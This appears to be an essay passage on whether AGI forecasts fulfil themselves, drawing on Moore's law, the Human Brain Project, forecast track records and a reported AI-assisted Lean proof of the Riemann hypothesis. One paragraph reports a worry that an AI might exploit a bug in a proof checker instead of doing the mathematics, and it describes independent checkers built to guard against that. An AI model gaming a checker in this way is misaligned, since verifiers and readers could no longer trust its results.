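If AGI arrived, an observer could nearly rule out a bubble but would learn little about whether belief in the forecast had helped bring it about. A longer record of forecasts wouldn't help much either. Someone who gave many technologies with thresholds a 70 percent chance, and whom investors always believed, would be right about 70 percent of the time and look like an excellent forecaster.

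The observer would need evidence about what happens without funding. AGI research in the early 2000s is a rough example, since it had believers and very little funding, and produced nothing like today's models. But computers were also much slower then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

### Moore's law as a prophecy

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted in the mid-1960s that the number of components on an advanced microchip would keep doubling every year. The doubling time gradually lengthened, but the pattern lasted for decades. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that engineers and investors helped make this prediction, known as Moore's law, come true by using it to decide what to build and fund.

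MacKenzie's most detailed evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in that business roughly agreed on how quickly the machines would improve, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert led him to expect a fourfold gain from better chips, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. The shared estimate also limited designers' ambitions, because managers and financiers would have objected to a still faster machine that cost more and was more likely to fail.

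Chipmakers had a particular need for a shared prediction, as the historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools for each. These companies can't see all of one another's plans, so they need a common target, which the industry wrote into an official roadmap. Even chief executives felt unable to depart from it because they believed their suppliers and rivals wouldn't. Gordon Moore came to regard his law as "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

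Mody mentions the writer Kevin Kelly, who doesn't accept this account. Kelly thinks the pace was inherent in the materials and that people could have done little to speed it up, or perhaps even to slow it down. In the model, his view corresponds to a P that doesn't depend on spending, while MacKenzie's is closer to the threshold. They could still disagree about why the prediction kept coming true after it had done so for half a century.

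MacKenzie doesn't think belief alone is enough to make a forecast come true. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but the planes didn't. He admits that he knew of almost no published research on what had caused Moore's law, so his argument about microchips relies partly on what he had learned about supercomputers.

The comparison with AGI is also imperfect. Each new chip was a modest improvement on one that already worked, and within a few years it was clear whether the industry had met its target. AGI has no agreed specification, so investors can't tell as easily whether their money is bringing it closer. They can still see whether models are improving, while investors in some other ambitious projects had no comparable evidence of progress.

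A prophecy can also come true because its opponents give up. MacKenzie describes people who disliked the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles, since it might tempt a government to strike first, but didn't oppose it because they assumed nobody could stop it. Their silence made it easier to keep improving the missiles' accuracy. People who dislike the idea of AGI but consider it inevitable may likewise be making it easier for AI companies to pursue it.

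Other beliefs undermine themselves. MacKenzie's example is safety, since people who trust a computer system too much may become careless with it. Forecasts of AGI could undermine themselves too. Suppose the chance of AGI is 0.7 if governments leave AI alone and 0.1 if they restrict it, and they restrict it whenever people put the chance above 0.4. No belief is then self-consistent. If people believe 0.7, governments restrict AI and the chance falls to 0.1, but if people believe 0.1, governments do nothing and it rises to 0.7. A forecaster who warned of AGI and was believed would probably look wrong afterward.

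### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). Four years later, the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he had founded, as one of two long-term research programs meant to boost European industry.

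The Human Brain Project's backers promised €1 billion and eventually provided €607 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023). Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubted that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The belief that a human brain could be simulated attracted the money, as in the model, but the project ended in 2023 without simulating one.

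It did produce useful science. Researchers mapped about 200 brain structures in three dimensions and identified six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. They also began a trial with 356 people to test whether a digital model of a patient's brain can help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures.

Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, had criticized it two years earlier. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021), he calls the promise of a digital brain a "neuromyth" and traces how the project's goal changed from building a brain to building databases and atlases that other scientists could use. Van Lente's sequence helps to explain the change, since the researchers had to deliver something after taking the money, and they were able to produce an atlas.

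Markram's supporters could reply that the project received only about 60 percent of its promised funding, so it may have fallen short of the threshold. The failure alone can't refute them, because a believer can always put the threshold just above whatever people spent. But Frégnac gives a reason to doubt that more money would have been enough. Much of the data came from slices of rat and mouse brain, with no link to what an animal perceived or did, so even with a bigger computer the researchers would have had little way of checking whether a simulated brain worked like a real one.

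### How forecasters have done

AI developers can check their progress more easily, and others can now score many forecasts of it. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons you would have done pretty well if you had taken what they expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it.

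AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

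The record is more mixed than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecasts in another set were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult mathematics, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

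Some of the boldest forecasters expected too much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment of the *AI 2027* scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that follows the loudest public predictions, had counted four misses among the five it had settled by August. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site looks for loud predictions, it will find more exaggeration than a survey does.

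Experts and superforecasters remain much more cautious than company leaders in their forecasts of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that set a demanding standard. An AI system would have to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

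The same panel underestimated how fast AI would improve in the near term. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, with an 80 percent success rate. An Anthropic model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. This gives some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but not a very strong one, because the panel's standard covers every office job as well as programming. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

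The panelists had to predict when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. This gives a clear way to settle the forecast, but it also makes the forecast partly about their own future beliefs. A system that met the standard would still not count if most panelists refused to call it AGI.

Progress could have been self-fulfilling even though Todd's findings show that it outran what most people believed. The b in the model should be the belief of people who control money, and superforecasters control very little of it. Company leaders do control money, and their forecasts were closest to what happened. They may have known more about their own models, or they may have spent enough to make their forecasts come true. Both are probably part of the explanation, and Todd's scores can't separate them.

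How forecasters revise their dates is a little more informative. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. People who only wanted to keep up enthusiasm would have had no reason to push their dates back. Shane Legg's date, by contrast, hardly moved in 16 years, although the money available to AI developers grew enormously. If his forecast proves right, that may be partly because he correctly anticipated how much other people would spend.

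### Results that don't depend on belief

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains the problem and its history for general readers.

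Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check that every step of an argument follows from earlier ones. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what they checked. The code compiled without errors and proved the formal statement that experts had already vetted, not an easier one. Several separate programs then checked the proof.

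The volunteers used several programs because any one of them might contain a bug. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen an AI try this unless told to. He and others still encouraged people to write independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share the same mistake, and he wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

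A proof of this kind is unlike most of what MacKenzie discusses. A bank can fail because enough people expect it to, and money is useful only as long as people expect others to accept it. If everyone stopped believing in AGI, AI investment would collapse, but the proof would still be correct. Belief may have helped pay for Claude and for Alpöge's time, but it couldn't make an invalid step valid. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis on the same day, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

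AI has done a good deal of other mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. By September, models were answering 94 percent of the FrontierMath problems, which a computer can mark regardless of who answers them.

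These results show that the money has bought real abilities, so AI spending as a whole hasn't been a bubble like the one in the model, where money buys almost no chance of success. They don't settle how likely AGI is, because Alpöge guided Claude for months, and an AI system can excel at mathematics while lacking other abilities that most definitions of AGI require. It is also unclear how much less AI could have done with, say, a tenth of the money.

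### Texts that assumed AGI was infeasible

Some critical writing from 2024 and 2025, including Belsunces Gonçalves's paper on deep hype, assumed that AGI was infeasible. A writer in December 2026 can still argue that it is, but can no longer expect readers to accept it as a premise.

One common reason for the premise, that a program trained to predict words can only recombine what people have already written, has held up especially poorly. Emily Bender and colleagues popularized this idea in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots". When Alpöge released his proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The proof draws on a great deal of existing number theory, but no person had put it together.

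In 2025 it was reasonable to expect slower progress, as the typical AI researcher did. The mistake was to put the expectation into a definition or an opening paragraph, where nobody had to defend it. The arguments that depended on it now need an estimate of how likely AGI is.

Much of the same writing still holds because it did not depend on the premise. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle which kinds of work and intelligence a definition of AGI should count. Hanna and Bender's objection to using AI against homelessness also holds. Better models may help California plan housing, but somebody still has to pay for it and persuade the neighbors to allow it.

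Skeptics' forecasts can be self-fulfilling too. If AGI requires investment above some threshold, and investors in 2024 had believed the critics who said it wasn't coming, they would have spent less, and the critics would probably have been right. The critics might then have taken the result as proof that AGI had never been possible, even though investors hadn't spent enough to find out.
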